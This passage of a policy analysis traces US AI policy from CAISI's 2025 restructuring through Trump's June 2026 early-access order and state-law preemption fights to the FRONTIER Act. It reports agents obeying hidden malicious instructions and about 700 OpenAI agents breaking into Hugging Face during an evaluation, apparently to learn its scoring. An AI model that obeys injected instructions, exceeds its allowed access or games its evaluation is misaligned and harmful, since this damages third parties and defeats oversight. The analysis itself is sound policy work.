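Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore restructure it without Congress. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks, which the House Science Committee lists:

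- to be industry's main contact in government for AI testing;
- to run unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- to lead evaluations of American and adversary systems;
- to develop evaluation methods with other agencies;
- to make voluntary agreements with AI companies;
- to work with NIST on guidelines and promote American dominance of international standards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and added competition with other countries to its mission. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI's core work is still testing for security risks under voluntary agreements, as it was at the old institute, which signed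 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

The White House's action plan then expanded CAISI's work to include studying interpretability (how models work inside), control (keeping them under human direction) and robustness (how well they withstand attack). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, likewise lists interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity among the plan's research priorities in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*. The plan closely matches the task force on evaluation science. Whether CAISI can do all this depends on its staff and budget, which Congress controls, and on companies' willingness to give it access.

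### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration asked nothing more of frontier developers in its first sixteen months. The arrival of models with strong hacking abilities led it to reconsider. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Mondaq, a legal news site, called a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI down.

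Trump had nearly signed a broader version of the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that he called off a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, reportedly after calls from Sacks, who had left his White House role, and other technology leaders. The concern was that the earlier version could hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

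Under the order, agencies first develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides whether a model meets it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer may ask for that decision while still building the model. If the model meets the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may choose those partners together with officials. The partners can then look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same tool.

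An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days. Some press accounts, including the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), describe the 30 days as running until the general release. The law firms read the period as ending earlier, when the trusted partners get the model, which would mean the public could wait longer.

Every step is optional for the developer. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to carry out their part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the assessments to build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which cover biological, chemical and cyber risks.

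| | Biden's reporting duty | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Yes | No |
| Trigger | Computing power used in training | Cyber abilities in classified tests |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Reports | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | From the planning of training onwards | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |

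Trump's version is better designed in two respects, though its weakness is that developers can decline to take part. Hacking tests measure the danger more directly than a count of training operations, which more efficient training methods can make obsolete. Officials with access to a model can also check the developer's claims about it.

The order addresses early access to models, on which the task force gave no advice. A small, voluntary step based on evaluation is consistent with the members' preference for incremental policy. Giving the decision to the NSA is rather inconsistent with sectoral regulation, since the agency regulates no industry and works largely in secret.

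### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that the developers with the most reason to skip a voluntary 30-day review are the ones whose models officials most need to see. These include developers with alarming test results and those racing a competitor to market. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" and called on Congress to act, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

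Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that the leading developers already cooperate because they sell to the government, want its help against foreign hackers and would look reckless if they refused. This is probably right for the few companies that already have agreements with CAISI, but it is less convincing for a new entrant or for a cooperative company under financial pressure.

The case for voluntary disclosure also rests on speed and secrecy. Trump worried about competitiveness, and Obernolte about proprietary information. But Biden's reporting requirement imposed no waiting period, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to write a quarterly report. Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a government file describing every frontier model would attract spies. However, the Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of confidential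 business information, and voluntary access creates a similar risk, which is why the June order includes protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

A better objection to Biden's reporting duty concerns its legal basis. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War, and using it for permanent supervision of a commercial technology left the duty open to challenge in court. But this objection applies only to imposing the duty by executive order, and Congress could resolve it by passing a narrow reporting statute. The task force's incremental approach would allow for such a statute.

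The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Once officials have tests, thresholds and secure ways to handle models, Congress could make participation compulsory with a much shorter bill.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a month after Trump signed the order, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

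Access to models before release would not have prevented the damage the agents did, because it happened during the company's own testing. Biden's reporting duty might have given officials earlier warning, since it covered test results and listed loss of human control as a risk. But the security measures companies had to report were meant to prevent theft, and the duty set no standard for containing agents.

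The clearest federal response used existing powers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The task force had envisioned existing regulators applying existing law in this way. But consumer law fits the break-in awkwardly, because it covers unfair or deceptive treatment of customers and the most direct victim was another company.

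Trump responded on 4 October 2026 by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the FTC's chairman as joint head, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

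Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. The FTC's chairman is in an odd position because he helps run a body that promotes American AI and consults its developers while his agency investigates two of them.

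The House task force had not recommended such a body. The select committee that Obernolte wanted could have held public hearings and drafted bills, whereas the Force answers to the president. Trump's new interest in AI risk did not extend to binding rules. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

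## State AI laws and federal preemption

While federal policy towards AI developers stayed mostly voluntary, state legislatures passed binding laws. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois later passed laws on the safety of frontier models. Congress could preempt these laws, meaning override them with federal law. The task force deliberately left open whether Congress should do so, but Trump has pursued preemption since 2025.

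### What the task force wrote

The Constitution makes federal law supreme where it conflicts with state law. In its chapter on preemption, the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024) described two ways federal law can displace state law. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, a court infers the displacement, for instance because nobody could obey both laws, or because Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for state law.

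Congress can also set a floor, which lets states impose stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which does not. For example, if a federal statute gave developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, New York could still demand a report within three days only if the federal deadline were a floor.

A moratorium stops states from regulating for a fixed "learning period" while lawmakers find out what rules they need. The members warned that learning periods can in effect become permanent. In 1998, Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

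The chapter's only recommendation is that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in different sectors. The members called preemption a tool with complex legal and policy consequences and did not advise Congress for or against using it.

### The case for one national rule

The argument for preemption has three premises, and each has a serious objection.

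The argument for federal preemption starts from the premise that AI crosses state lines. A developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere, so a California rule can change what someone in Ohio gets. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, told The Spokesman-Review that he generally supports states' rights but thinks Congress should set the standards for AI because it has authority over interstate commerce. The objection is that many uses of AI are local. Landlords use it to screen tenants and school districts use it to teach, and states have long regulated housing and schools to suit their own needs. The premise is therefore a stronger argument for national rules on training models than on using them.

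Supporters also argue that differing laws raise costs. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that a patchwork of state laws would hold companies back against China and do little for consumers. Trump said companies could forget about investing if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Fine Day Radio's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations*. He exaggerated, since the California and New York frontier laws require safety plans and reports but not approval. But the cost is real, especially for small companies that cannot afford lawyers in every state. It has to be weighed against the information that states produce by experimenting. Colorado delayed its law and then replaced it, and other legislatures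 could learn from that without repeating it.

The last premise, that Congress can replace the patchwork of state laws with one federal rule, is correct, but Congress has not yet done so. Preempting state laws without passing federal rules would leave a gap in regulation, and most of the later dispute has been about this.

In its chapter on preemption, the task force acknowledges that differing state laws burden interstate business and that states can experiment and respond to local conditions. The objection that preemption would leave a regulatory void comes mainly from the debates of 2025 and 2026, although the task force members' warning about learning periods supports it.

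### The moratorium and the Action Plan

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. The White House backed the bill, and David Sacks and Howard Lutnick publicly defended the ban. Obernolte, whose task force had warned about learning periods five months earlier, also publicly defended the ban.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, traced its changes through successive Senate drafts. Senator Ted Cruz first dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, he tied enforcement more closely to BEAD, the federal broadband programme. The bill added $500 million to BEAD, but the think tank argued that states would probably have risked their share of the full $42.5 billion.

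On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the result to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer groups and some Republicans.

Three weeks later, the White House took a milder position in its AI Action Plan. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It objected to "burdensome" state rules but said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define either term.

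Republican leaders in the House, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, revived preemption in the autumn and considered adding it to the annual defence bill. Quinlan (2025) reported on the attempt in November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump had an executive order ready but held it back after the leaders asked for more time to legislate, according to NOTUS. The leaders again failed to pass preemption, and Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025.

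### What the December order can do

In Executive Order 14365, Trump gave federal bodies several tasks:

- The Attorney General was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for BEAD money left over after network construction.
- Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
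- The FTC was to explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

Trump exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI from the proposed bill, but the exemptions do not stop the government's lawyers from challenging those laws. Sacks promised that the administration would challenge only "the most onerous examples of state regulations", according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

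A president can order lawsuits without Congress, but the government needs a legal ground for each one. It can argue that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce, compels speech or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The commerce argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that raised costs for farmers in other states. Trump's preference for light regulation cannot support the conflict argument, because it is not federal law.

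Grant conditions can work faster, since a state may give up a law to keep its federal funding. But Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add only the conditions that a statute allows, and a state must be able to know those conditions before it accepts the grant. According to ALXnow, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who served on the task force, said that using federal money to block state laws probably violates the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

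An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. California's law binds developers until a court strikes it down, Congress preempts it or California repeals it.

### Pressure without a ruling

By late November 2026, no court had decided whether the administration's arguments could defeat a state AI law. The closest case was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled. The new law relies on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

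The lawsuits may have hastened that change, but Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had delayed it before Trump's order. Utah is a clearer example of federal pressure, and the administration needed no legal authority to apply it. A frontier AI bill proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

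The FTC followed in July 2026 with a draft policy statement based on implied preemption. It would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so a judge could ignore it. But a company facing a state lawsuit could cite it in its defence, and a cautious legislature might drop a bill to avoid a dispute over preemption.

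The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children. The White House also recommended relying on existing regulators rather than creating a new one for AI, which matches the task force's support for sectoral regulation. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

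### The former leaders turn to legislation

Obernolte and Lieu, who had led the task force together, disagreed about how far preemption should go but agreed that Congress had to enact it. An executive order can start lawsuits, but companies need a statute to get a national rule that stays in force under the next president. The day after Trump signed the December order, Lieu said in a statement from his office that only Congress could create a national framework that overrides state laws. "Executive overreach wastes time and is never a substitute for lawmaking," he added. Obernolte wanted the same result as Trump but pursued it through a bill.

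On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate what happens after a developer releases a model.

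In exchange for preemption, the draft would require frontier developers to prepare risk plans before releasing a model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would also write CAISI, the federal model-testing body, into statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption clause could displace the three state frontier laws. The outcome would depend on where development ends, because a duty to publish a safety plan before release looks like regulation of development, but a duty to report an accident afterwards probably does not.

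The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the House draft bill the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was wary of strict requirements on companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

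The House Democrats' own AI commission opposed the proposal within hours, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu praised the sponsors for starting the work but objected to the three-year override of state laws. In an interview his office published, he said a ceiling on state law would need a very strong federal standard.

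### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the proposal and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, including Scott Franklin of Florida, another Republican from the task force. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting duty, and its requirements grow with the size of the developer:

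- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.
- Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have a licensed outside organisation assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low.

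The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it with new findings. The bill goes much further than Biden's reporting duty, which Obernolte had criticised, but Congress itself would impose the requirements and limit how officials could use their powers.

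In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. They would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchasing. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal duties. The sponsors aimed the clause at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The word "new" might cause disputes, because a state could argue that it doesn't cover a duty the state imposed before the federal statute.

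| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Risk plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Public reports, audits, outside assessment, emergency orders |
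| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | An updated version of the July bill |

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms changed the negotiations over preemption. On 9 November Lieu said he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards, and on 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. Lieu is open to some preemption. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", and he is now drafting a bill that would set minimum federal standards for testing, auditing and disclosure and let states go further.

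Trahan made a similar shift on 19 November, when she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. A federal floor would protect people in states with weak laws or none, but without much of the uniformity that companies want. Officials or judges would also have to decide which of two laws is "more protective" when, for example, one requires faster reports and the other stricter audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) presents Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, as the industry's chief advocate.

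At the start of December 2026, Trahan had not published the revised text, and H.R. 9925 had not become law. Like every pending bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

### A departure or a gap?

Trump's policy looks like a departure from the task force's recommendation if that recommendation is read as advice about the order in which to act. The members wanted Congress to study existing rules before deciding, to legislate in small steps and to be careful with learning periods. The administration supported a ten-year ban on state rules without federal rules to replace them, then began pressing states through lawsuits and grants without waiting for the study. The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws is a poor substitute for that study because it covers the burdens of state laws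 but omits their benefits and the federal rules that already apply.

The task force arguably left a gap, because its members never said whether Congress should preempt state laws. They addressed their advice to Congress, and asking for a study did not commit them to protecting state laws in the meantime. Obernolte and Lieu have each since accepted some preemption, so the goal itself can hardly contradict the report they signed. In March 2026, the White House also followed the route the members had described when it recommended that Congress pass a statute.

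The task force therefore left open whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, and Trump set his own policy. His support for the moratorium and his December order departed from the task force's method, because he tried to restrict state laws before Congress had studied them or agreed on a replacement.
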